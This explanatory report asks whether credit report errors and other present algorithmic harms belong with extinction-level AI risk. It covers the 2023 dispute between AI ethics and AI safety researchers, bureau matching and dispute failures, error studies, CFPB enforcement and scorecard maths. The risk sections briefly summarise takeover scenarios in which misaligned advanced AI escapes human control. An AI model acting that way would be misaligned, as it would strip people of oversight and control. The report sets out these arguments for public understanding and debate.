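# Whether Credit Report Errors and Other Present-Day Algorithmic Harms Are an AI Risk Worth Prioritising

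## Credit reports, automated decisions and the dispute over AI risk

Some people use "AI risk" to mean the harm that automated systems already do, such as when a lender rejects an applicant because a credit report lists someone else's debt. Others use it to mean the chance that far more capable AI systems will escape human control and kill everyone. Since 2023, researchers, journalists and lawmakers have argued publicly about whether these belong to one subject and how to divide money and attention between them.

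ProPublica (2026) interviewed Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit report wrongly listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan as hers. Her credit score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the three big US credit reporting companies, and then through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. All three companies answered that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she sent a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible for it, but TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. Sheppard had hoped to move with her disabled father into a more accessible home, but thought she could no longer qualify to buy one. A decade of mortgage payments were missing from the file of Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, and one lender after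 another told him he had too few years of credit to refinance.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the declaration.

A person can lose a mortgage over a misfiled student loan without any advanced AI being involved. How both this error and human extinction can be AI risks depends partly on what the term "AI risk" covers.

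### Credit reports and scores

A credit report is a file on a person's borrowing and repayment that a private company, called a credit bureau, keeps and sells to lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. The three large US bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. According to the CFPB's *What is a credit report?*, the file often holds identifying details such as addresses and a Social Security number, the balance and payment history of each account, debts that have gone to collectors, and public records such as bankruptcies. It also lists the companies that have looked at it. It doesn't include income or assets (Congressional Research Service, *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues*, 2024), so a high earner with a false default on file looks much like any other defaulter.

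Credit bureaus depend on data from furnishers, which are lenders, debt collectors and other bodies that report to them voluntarily. Each account that a furnisher reports becomes a "tradeline" in the person's file. Some furnishers report every payment while others report only missed ones, and only some include penalties and fees in the sum owed. A furnisher also need not report to every bureau. Three files on the same person can therefore differ even if nobody has made a mistake. Files can also contain outright mistakes, and the National Consumer Law Center (2026), a US advocacy group, cites a federal study in which five percent of consumers had errors that could bring them less favorable terms.

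A credit score is a number, computed from a credit report, that ranks people by their estimated chance of repaying. It is usually based on payment history, the length of the credit history, and "utilization", the share of available credit in use. Someone who has charged $3,000 to a card with a $5,000 limit has a utilization of 60%, and high utilization lowers the score. The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons why one person has many scores. Scoring firms predict different things, such as default on a mortgage or on a credit card, they buy data from different bureaus, and each weighs the data by its own proprietary formula. Applicants usually cannot see the score used in a decision until after it is made.

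Lenders use credit reports and scores to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Insurers use consumer data to set premiums, landlords use it to screen tenants, and employers use it, with the applicant's permission, to screen candidates. Banks buy reports from specialist bureaus before they open a checking account. Government agencies also use reports to check whether someone is eligible for assistance, according to the CFPB's *List of consumer reporting companies*. One wrong tradeline can therefore affect much more than the loan it describes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives Americans the right to learn when a report has counted against them and to dispute its contents, the right Sheppard was trying to use.

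### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person, using either fixed rules or a model learned from data. For example, a lender's software may reject everyone below a cutoff, or an official may act on a number that a program has produced. A credit report can be an input to such a decision, but it is not itself a decision.

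Official definitions of automated decision-making differ on how much human involvement exempts a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which governs federal departments, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from simple rules to neural networks. *Lineage Entries*, by Winters, Cavello and Richardson, traces the term through US bills and regulations. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill, covered any system whose computed result serves as a basis for a decision. Critics complain that such a broad definition would include a spreadsheet. Cavello replies that a spreadsheet is a consequential technology if people use it to make consequential decisions. California's privacy regulator chose a narrower test in 2025. It covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces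 human decision-making, and a business is exempt if a person who understands the output also reviews other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

The Canadian wording and that of the 2022 bill cover a score that a loan officer considers alongside the rest of the application and may overrule, but California's wording does not. None of the three requires machine learning, so a simple formula can qualify, as can a neural network.

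### Present harms, catastrophe and extinction

Present harms are those that automated decision systems already cause to identifiable people. Credit files that list false debts, false defaults or another person's records are among the most ordinary examples.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* describes one route to it, in which companies, governments and militaries hand more and more work to autonomous systems and cut back on expensive human checks because they fear losing to competitors, until the systems fill critical roles and people can no longer regain control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity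 would survive it.

The basic case for existential risk, as the mathematician Olle Häggström sets it out, is that people could, in the not-too-distant future, build a machine vastly better than humans at the thinking needed to take over the world. Unless its makers ensure that its goals match human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström also objects to calling present harms "near-term" and catastrophe "long-term". In 2020 a leading estimate put transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many forecasts had fallen to under ten years. The "near-term" label is also misleading, since Congress was already legislating about credit files in 1970.

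### The quarrel of 2023

In an open letter published on March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, replied on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), the research group that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" instead of exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this focus on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future.

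The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement followed on May 30. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories besides Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Its sponsors acknowledged other problems. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the preamble referred to a broad spectrum of urgent risks and explained that the most severe ones were hard to raise in public. In its press release, the Center called it crucial to address the harm that people were already feeling.

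That did not satisfy the critics. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected some of the first replies. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, thought that a focus on extinction implied that other harms were not happening or did not matter. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called existential risk a fantasy and the statement an attempt to interfere with regulation, and suspected that its target was the European Union's coming AI Act. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In reply, the philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that *Nature* lacked the expertise to be confident that the risk was low enough.

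The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on algorithmic harm, issued a counter-statement the same month. VentureBeat reported over 150 signatures at the time, and the list later passed 250. The text on the FAccT website warns of harm from "AI systems of all levels of complexity and capability", which is broad enough to include a benefits calculator. People from both sides of the dispute signed it. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who work on catastrophic risk, are on the list, as is Alan Chan, who had helped to draft the extinction statement and collect names for it.

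Alex Hanna and Emily Bender put the objection most bluntly that summer, in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, and discrimination in housing and health care, and that companies use the phrase "existential risk" to misdirect regulators. Credit files appear in neither their list nor the DAIR reply, although few automated harms have a longer history.

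*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) repeated the charge in September 2026. In November, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reported a similar complaint from the business scholar Ethan Mollick. Researchers have since tried to settle by experiment whether talk of extinction takes anything away from people like Sheppard.

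### Two research communities

The dispute is between researchers in AI ethics, who focus on present harms and injustice, and researchers in AI safety, who focus on the behaviour and misuse of highly capable systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to philosophers of existential risk such as Nick Bostrom, and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethicist looks for an existing inequity that the system has copied and scaled up. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that most work on models' internal mechanisms is done only within AI safety, while bias, fairness and effects on labour are studied mainly in AI ethics.

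Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the two groups are, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors by keywords and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. But about half of the authors with two or more papers (2,328 of 4,564) had used keywords from both fields, so the groups seem to be separated more by co-authorship than by subject.

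The border between AI safety and AI ethics is partly a convention. *Whose Safety?* (2026), another survey of the literature, assigns social bias in language models to ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. It counts 690 papers on social bias and demeaning portrayals of groups and 25 on public-sector AI, so wrong decisions by government software are a small topic even within AI ethics.

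### Three questions and four answers

People who argue about "AI risk" often run three questions together.

The classification question is whether a false debt on a credit report and a machine takeover belong to the same category. The priority question is how much effort each deserves and from whom, since a consumer lawyer and a machine-learning researcher cannot simply do each other's work. The gateway question is whether present harms lead to the larger risk, or whether work on them prepares anyone to deal with it. The legal scholar Ryan Calo made a gateway claim in 2023 when he said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating trends such as inequality.

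Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Someone might put both dangers in one category and still want to spend a thousand times more on preventing extinction. Someone else might deny that they share a category, yet think that auditors trained on auditing credit scores will be useful when frontier AI needs auditing. Janet Haven, head of the research institute Data & Society, granted in a statement to the US Senate that doomsday is a risk. She disputed only its priority, and wanted policy to concentrate on the urgent problems Americans have today.

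Four positions recur in the debate:

- Present harms come first, because they are happening to real people while extinction is hypothetical (Hanna and Bender, and more mildly Haven).
- Catastrophic risk comes first, because the stakes are larger: Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, considers replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he wants urgent action on those too.
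- Both are one problem, because they share root causes, which Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, identify as systems that do not reliably behave as their designers intend and firms that compete with little accountability.
- They are separate problems, which Sætra and Danaher would have governments and companies manage side by side, each in proportion to its likelihood and impact.

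## How false entries get into credit reports and stay there

A false entry gets onto a credit report when a furnisher sends wrong data or a bureau attaches someone else's data to the file. It stays there if the dispute process fails, as it did with Rebecca Sheppard's student loan. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 law that gave her the right to dispute the loan, requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when they prepare reports. It also requires them to reinvestigate disputed entries free of charge, and to correct or delete whatever proves to be wrong or impossible to verify.

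Neither duty guarantees an accurate report. A bureau that follows reasonable procedures but still sells a false report has not broken the law, so someone who sues over a false debt has to show that the debt is false and identify what the bureau did wrong.

### From the furnisher to the file

About 30,000 data suppliers, known as furnishers, send information on roughly 200 million people to the three large US credit bureaus, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). Congress had told the commission, a consumer protection agency, to measure how accurate credit reports are. Furnishers use a standard layout called Metro 2, which has fixed fields for each account's balance, status and dates. Any error in a lender's own records goes into those fields unchanged. If a clerk credits a payment to the wrong account, the lender reports a missed payment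 to the bureau.

Under the FCRA, most unpaid debts must come off a report about seven years after the original missed payment, even if the debt is sold. A collector that buys the debt and reports a later date for the missed payment can keep it on file for years too long.

Identity theft produces false entries even when every system works as designed. A thief opens a credit card with a victim's name, birth date and Social Security number, and never pays. The bank truthfully reports a default, and the bureau's software matches it perfectly to the victim's file. The FCRA requires a bureau to block such an entry within four business days after the victim sends proof of identity, an identity theft report and a statement that the transaction was not theirs.

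The bureau's own main task is matching, which means deciding which file a new record belongs to. A Social Security number would settle most cases, but it is often missing. Applicants also misremember their numbers, and typists miscopy them. The FTC explains that the bureaus therefore accept a record whose number does not match if the other details match strongly enough. A rule that is too strict splits one person's history between two files, while one that is too loose puts two people's debts in the same file, which the industry calls a mixed file. Lenders, the bureaus' paying customers, have some reason to prefer loose matching because they usually lose more from an unforeseen default than from turning away a good applicant.

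Relatives are especially easy to mix up. In July 2026 a Texas jury awarded $95,000 to Ronald Garcia Delgado, a Venezuelan immigrant whose Experian file contained his son's bad debts. Lenders had turned him down several times. Consumer Justice Law Firm (2026), which represented him, says that Experian's software matched the two men by first name and address, although they were born 24 years apart. Equifax and TransUnion had kept them separate, so the mistake was avoidable.

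A large share of disputes are about debts that people say are not theirs. In the FTC's data, people said the account was "not mine" in about 35% of complaints about ordinary accounts and over 80% of complaints about debts in collection. Some of them may not have recognised the name of a collector that had bought their debt.

A bureau can also sell lenders a wrong score based on a correct file. In 2022 Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores for three weeks. The CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* attributes the errors to "test code" that the company had introduced into a live scoring server. Equifax later agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the errors, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. Consumers could not have found the problem by checking their credit reports, because the entries in them were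 unaffected.

### Matching by name alone

Loose matching does the most damage when the software is looking for something rare. Suppose that a bureau compares 200 million files with a government watch list, using only first and last names, and that each innocent person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a name with someone on the list. The expected number of false positives, meaning people whom the system flags wrongly, is

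200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 20,000.

Suppose also that 200 people on the list have a US credit file, and that the software finds all of them. It then raises 20,200 alerts, of which only 200, or about 1%, are correct. The software wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000, but innocent people outnumber the true matches by a million to one, so most alerts are false.

If the list gives full birth dates, software that requires them to match too would avoid almost all of these errors. Adults' birth dates, spread over sixty years, fall on about 22,000 different days, so only about one of the 20,000 false alerts should remain.

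TransUnion sold a product of this kind. It compared first and last names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others US businesses may not deal with, but it did not check birth dates. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer pulled his credit report, saw an alert that his name matched the list, and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car.

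Over about seven months in 2011, TransUnion told 8,185 people that their names were potential matches. Ramirez sued on their behalf, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the group could not claim damages in federal court.

TransUnion had sent reports with the alert to businesses for 1,853 members of the class. The Court held that these people had suffered a real injury, similar to defamation. For the other 6,332, TransUnion had kept the alert in its files during the period the case covered. Federal courts may hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a "concrete" harm. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned for the majority that an unsent alert harms nobody, just as an insulting letter does no harm while its author keeps it in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs replied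 that there had been a serious risk of TransUnion sending the alert. Kavanaugh answered that a risk of future harm can justify a court order to prevent that harm, but not damages, unless the harm comes about or the risk itself causes a separate injury. Most of the 6,332 had not shown that they knew of the alert.

Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought it enough that Congress had given each person a right to accurate procedures and that TransUnion had violated it. He also pointed out that TransUnion had sent alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, which made the risk to the rest hard to dismiss. The ruling binds only federal courts, so a state court may still hear such a claim. But the ruling gives bureaus less reason to fix a loose matching rule early, since they face little liability for a false label they have not yet sold.

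### How a dispute comes back "verified"

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax contains an unusually detailed public account of what happens to a dispute. Equifax was processing about 765,000 disputes a month. It agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

People dispute an entry by post, by phone or on Equifax's website. Equifax then has five business days to notify the furnisher and pass on all the relevant information. It has 30 days to finish investigating, or 45 if the consumer sends more evidence during that time.

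Equifax first turns the complaint into a code. Agents handling letters and calls pick from a list of numeric codes for general kinds of dispute, and the CFPB found that the company's procedures steered them towards a few generic ones. A long letter about a divorce and a loan can easily be reduced to a code that means little more than "not mine". Agents could add a short text, but the CFPB found some of these "cryptic or garbled". Website users had to choose from set descriptions that corresponded to less than a quarter of the codes.

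For most disputed debts, Equifax sends one or two of these codes to the furnisher, along with any documents, through an electronic exchange called e-OSCAR. The furnisher answers with a two-digit code to tell Equifax to keep, change or delete the entry, but has no way to explain what it checked. The CFPB found that in the vast majority of disputes, Equifax followed the answer without reviewing it, even when the consumer's documents contradicted the furnisher.

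Verification is therefore often circular. The furnisher compares the disputed entry with the record it came from, the two match, and the bureau tells the consumer that the debt is verified. This check can catch an error introduced between the furnisher and the bureau, but not one in the furnisher's own records. It may also miss a mixed file, because a furnisher can truthfully confirm that an account exists and is overdue without establishing whose it is.

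The FCRA requires the bureau to consider documents that people submit as evidence, but Equifax accepted only a narrow range. A document generally had to show the person's name, address and full account number, and sometimes the furnisher's letterhead, so a genuine letter with a shortened account number could be rejected. The company did not publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected their evidence. Its agents broke company rules by not looking at most of the documents that people uploaded to its website. Between 2017 and 2019, Equifax also did not review the police reports and affidavits that identity theft victims uploaded, so it did not block the fraudulent debts from their credit reports.

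TransUnion's staffing may help explain why a bureau would prefer codes to reading disputes. In 2021, according to ProPublica, the company had 171 workers for disputes that covered 38 million items. If each worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, and a person handled every item, they had about 32 seconds per item. If software closed nine out of ten, they had a little over five minutes for each of the rest. TransUnion says it has since added staff but will not say how many.

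After someone disputed the same item twice within 90 days, Equifax presumed that any further disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no adequate way to tell whether a repeated dispute was unfounded or was a valid one that it had mishandled. Equifax also sent some people misleading results letters, which said both that an entry was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it. It wrote to about 250,000 people that an investigation was still under way when it had ended.

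An entry deleted after a successful dispute can reappear. When Equifax deletes an entry, it usually keeps a hidden record so that it can recognise the same debt if a furnisher reports it again. But the new report has to match the old one almost exactly in certain fields, and a different furnisher's name can be enough to prevent a match. A false debt that one collector sells to another can therefore come back under the new owner's name. The CFPB accused Experian of the same fault, and of accepting furnishers' answers even when they were plainly illogical. Experian denies the allegations.

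The dispute process does correct many errors. In the FTC's national study, 206 of the 262 people who filed disputes got at least one change to their reports. But they had help from a researcher, who went through the reports with them and drafted a letter stating exactly what was wrong and how to fix it.

### How common the errors are

That study, which the FTC delivered to Congress in December 2012, is still the best source on how often credit reports are wrong. Its researchers invited people at random from the bureaus' files. They sent more invitations and offered more money to those with low scores, who were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors. In all, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 reports. The researchers pulled the disputed reports again at least eight weeks after the disputes. The Fair Isaac Corporation, which produces the widely used FICO score, calculated how much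 the corrections had changed each person's score.

Reports for 262 people (26%) contained a possible error that could affect their score. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 people (21%). Scores changed for 129 (13%) and fell for nine of them. Most changes were small. The FTC reported that about one person in 20 had a change of more than 25 points and one in 250 had a change of more than 100, so Sheppard's loss of 85 points was unusually large. Corrections moved 52 people (5%) into a better risk category, so the errors could have raised their interest rate on a car loan. If that share held for all 200 million people with files, ten million would have had such an error.

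The researchers counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, so these figures leave out real errors that the bureau refused to fix. Of the people who asked for changes, 56 got none and another 109 got only some. The figures may also include accurate entries that the bureau removed anyway, since the CFPB found that Equifax had sometimes deleted accounts regardless of the furnisher's answer. It is hard to say whether the missed errors outnumber the accurate entries counted as errors.

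A 2011 study by the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), with funding from the credit bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, gave a lower estimate. PERC's researchers later compared it with the FTC study in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013).

| | FTC, share of people | FTC, share of reports | PERC, share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
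| Possible error | 26% (if it could affect a score) | 23.9% (any kind) | 19.1% (any kind) |
| Score rose after corrections | 12% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| Score rose by 25 points or more | not given | 2% | just under 1% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 5% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Much of the gap between the 5% and the 0.5% arises because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of reports. Someone with an error at only one of the three bureaus counts as an affected person, but only a third of their reports are affected. Turner and colleagues warn against mixing the two measures, although their abstract describes the FTC's 2.2%, which is a share of reports, as a share of "participants". The other main reason is that fewer of PERC's participants disputed what they found. Adjusting for this raises PERC's 0.5% to a little over 1%.

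The share of reports with errors measures the quality of the bureaus' databases, but the share of people with an error in at least one report is a better guide to harm, because lenders often combine all three reports and one bad file can be enough to hurt a borrower. On either measure, errors of some kind are common, but errors that change the terms of a loan are much rarer.

The FTC followed up with people whose disputes had failed. About a year after first contacting them, it reached 121 of the 179 who qualified. Thirty-seven now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still thought at least one entry was false, and half of them planned to give up. The most common reason was that the matter was unimportant or no longer interested them, but lack of time was the reason for nearly a quarter of the abandoned disputes. Forty per cent of the 121 said they were never told that the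 bureau had left the item unchanged. These answers rely on people's memory and their own view of who was right, so they cannot show how many of the 84 really had an error.

The researchers also pulled new reports for 202 people who had won a correction and found that a deleted entry had returned for two of them. That is reassuring compared with the CFPB's findings about Equifax, though the debts had only a year to pass to new collectors.

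All these data are old. Since then the bureaus have let people upload documents and have dropped court judgments, tax liens and many medical debts from reports, which may have reduced the number of errors. No later study appears to have repeated the FTC's design on a national sample. In 2024 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their own files. Nearly half of the roughly 4,000 who checked found a mistake, and more than a quarter found a serious one. But people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody tested the volunteers' claims through the dispute process, so the true shares in the whole population are probably lower.

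### Rising complaints and falling relief

A consumer whose dispute has failed can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the credit bureau and requires a response. ProPublica analysed the published results in March 2026 and found that Experian had granted relief, such as a change to the report, in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had just agreed to the consent order, showed no similar decline. From January 2025 to February 2026, more than 2.7 million complaints about credit reporting ended without relief.

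The bureaus reply that many complaints are not legitimate. They blame credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries whether or not they are true. Experian says it investigates "all legitimate" complaints. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to a different internal channel. The CFPB, under its new leadership, takes a similar view. It counted more than 150,000 credit reporting complaints in 2019 and over five million in 2025, and attributes the rise partly to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file on people's behalf.

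Errors alone can hardly explain growth on that scale, and many baseless complaints would lower the relief rate even if a bureau treated honest ones as before. The three bureaus together reported giving relief on 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Given Experian's relief rate, the other two must have accounted for nearly all of the 2025 total.

But bots and credit repair firms do not easily explain why Experian's rate collapsed while Equifax's held up, unless they targeted one company far more than the other. Definitions might explain part of the difference. The CFPB says companies had used different criteria for closing a complaint "with non-monetary relief", and it has since issued common ones. There is also evidence that the bureaus' filters catch honest people. The CFPB, under earlier leadership, and a House subcommittee both found that the bureaus' methods for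 spotting third-party complaints were too broad. TransUnion's postcard to Sheppard looks like an example.

The figures show that two bureaus sharply changed how they responded while their regulator was pulling back, but not how many of the 2.7 million complaints concerned real errors. That will become harder for outsiders to check, because the CFPB now tells people to dispute with the bureau before they complain, and the bureaus do not publish the results of those disputes. The agency has also decided to stop publishing what consumers write in their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

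### The regulator since 2025

In its last weeks under President Biden, the CFPB acted against two of the three bureaus. It sued Experian on January 7, 2025, and ten days later ordered Equifax to pay $15 million, improve its dispute website, stop relying on faulty information from creditors and stop automatically dismissing repeat disputes. Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for another five years.

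In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, became the CFPB's acting director and ordered almost all of its work to stop. In July 2024 the agency had approved a case against TransUnion over its handling of disputes, but it never brought the case, and settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration. It also dropped a separate lawsuit against TransUnion over allegedly deceptive practices. In November 2025 it ended an older order against the company, saying TransUnion had met its obligations.

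The CFPB's case against Experian survived, but Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026), a law firm's review of the year, counts six other credit reporting cases that the agency dismissed. The agency's new leadership had asked for time to reconsider the Experian suit, but a judge refused to pause it in March 2025 (Law360, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc*). Experian then argued that some of the claims were brought too late. In August the judge dismissed the complaint but let the agency amend it, and in October she rejected Experian's argument. The latest entry in the CFPB's own history of the case, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, dates from January 2026, when the two sides were still exchanging evidence. No court has yet ruled on whether Experian's investigations were a "sham", as the CFPB alleged.

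The agency's staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office report described in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. The agency had typically launched about 29 enforcement actions a year, but between April 2025 and October 2026 it launched one, against a financial technology company. In the twelve months to June 2026, it closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions against financial companies of all kinds, according to its report to Congress, cited in Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*.

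Courts have prevented deeper cuts at the CFPB. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of its workforce (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). In September a federal court in Oregon held that Vought had acted unlawfully in refusing to request the agency's funding (Legal 500, *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds*, 2026). Vought's term had already ended on August 1, and Mark Paoletta, the agency's chief legal officer, had taken over as acting director (Berry, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, 2026).

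The FTC can still sue credit bureaus, but it has no power to inspect them routinely. That leaves much of the enforcement to state attorneys general and to individuals who sue. Sheppard sued in January 2026. TransUnion settled with her shortly after ProPublica published her story. Equifax and Experian denied her claims, and her case against them was still pending when ProPublica next reported on it.

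## How a record becomes a refusal or a higher price

A lender's scoring formula treats every entry in a credit report as true. Someone else's default, listed by mistake, lowers the applicant's score as much as their own would, and the lower score can lead to a refusal or a higher interest rate.

### From a file to a number

Many lenders use scorecards, which add or subtract points for each feature of an application or credit file. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two of them by standard industry methods, using public data on 150,000 borrowers. The developer first sorts borrowers into bins, such as those who have never been 90 days late with a payment and those who have. Each bin then gets a "weight of evidence":

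weight of evidence = ln (share of all non-defaulters in the bin ÷ share of all defaulters in the bin)

People who had been 90 days late at least once had a weight of −2.302. Since e^2.302 is about 10, they were about ten times as common among later defaulters as among everyone else.

A logistic model combines the features. It estimates the odds of repayment, meaning the probability that someone repays divided by the probability that they default:

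ln (odds) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the weight of evidence for one feature, and the software picks the values of b and w that best fit the records of past borrowers. The last step turns the odds into a more convenient number. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the formula is

score = A + (20 ÷ ln 2) × ln (odds),

where A is a constant that fixes where the scale starts. The result is a plain sum of points, which a clerk could work out by hand, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out.

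One of Poretschkin's scorecards gives 6 points to people who have never been 90 days late and takes 36 from those who have. A single false report of such a delay therefore lowers a score by 42 points, which cuts the estimated odds of repayment to less than a quarter of their previous value. Monthly income matters much less, with only 11 points between earning under about $3,300 and earning over $10,000.

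A drop of 85 points, like Rebecca Sheppard's, divides the odds of repayment by 2^(85/20), or about 19. If a score of 600 means odds of 20 to 1, someone with a score of 680 has odds of 320 to 1, or a 0.3% chance of default. An error that lowers that person's score by 85 points, to 595, reduces the odds to about 17 to 1 and raises the estimated chance of default to 5.6%. Sheppard's own score came from a proprietary formula, so the change in her estimated odds may have been larger or smaller.

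### From the number to a decision

The simplest way to use a score is to set a cut-off. If a lender refuses everyone below 620, the person whose score fell from 680 to 595 gets no loan. Someone whose score fell from 780 to 695 because of the same error would still pass, and might never notice the error. The harm from a false entry therefore depends heavily on how close the person was to a cut-off, which helps explain why many errors have no effect while a few keep someone from getting a home.

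Lenders can also charge riskier borrowers more. Suppose a lender expects to lose $6,000 whenever someone defaults on a one-year loan of $10,000. The expected loss is about $19 if the chance of default is 0.3%, and about $337 if it is 5.6%. To cover the difference, the lender has to charge roughly three percentage points more interest, which the borrower pays even though the extra risk doesn't exist.

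The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for buyers with modest savings, has long used credit score cut-offs to decide who qualifies and how large a down payment they need. Its rules have allowed a down payment of 3.5% for scores of 580 and above, required 10% for scores from 500 to 579, and excluded anyone below 500. If an error lowered a buyer's score from 640 to 555, the down payment required on a $300,000 home would rise from $10,500 to $30,000.

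### One false record, many lenders

A person whom one lender refuses by mistake can normally try another. That works well if lenders make their mistakes independently, and badly if they all rely on the same false record. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants:

| | Lenders err independently | All read the same false record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused by at least one | 22.6% | 5% |
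| Wrongly refused by all five | 0.00003% | 5% |
| Average wrong refusals per applicant | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total number of wrong refusals is the same in both columns. Independent errors spread them across many applicants, so about one in three million is refused by every lender, whereas a shared error concentrates them all on one applicant in twenty. Real credit markets fall between the two, because an error at one bureau may not appear in the other two bureaus' files and lenders do not all use the same cut-off.

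Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice that lets one disease destroy a whole crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can cause harm even without an unexpected shock. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, mistakes included, whereas its own evaluator would give it an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm, yet the two would together hire better people if neither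 did.

It is less clear how large this loss is likely to be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on it for a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. The result applies only loosely to credit, because two firms cannot hire the same person, whereas a lender that approves a sound borrower does not use up the supply for other lenders.

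The concern about harm to the excluded person applies much better to credit report errors. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that a single arbitrary decision is usually not a moral wrong, but that the case changes when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, can exclude someone arbitrarily in many places. Five lenders that use different formulas but rely on the same false credit file fit that description. Lenders could defend a uniform refusal if the applicant really had defaulted, but not if the refusal was based on a misfiled debt.

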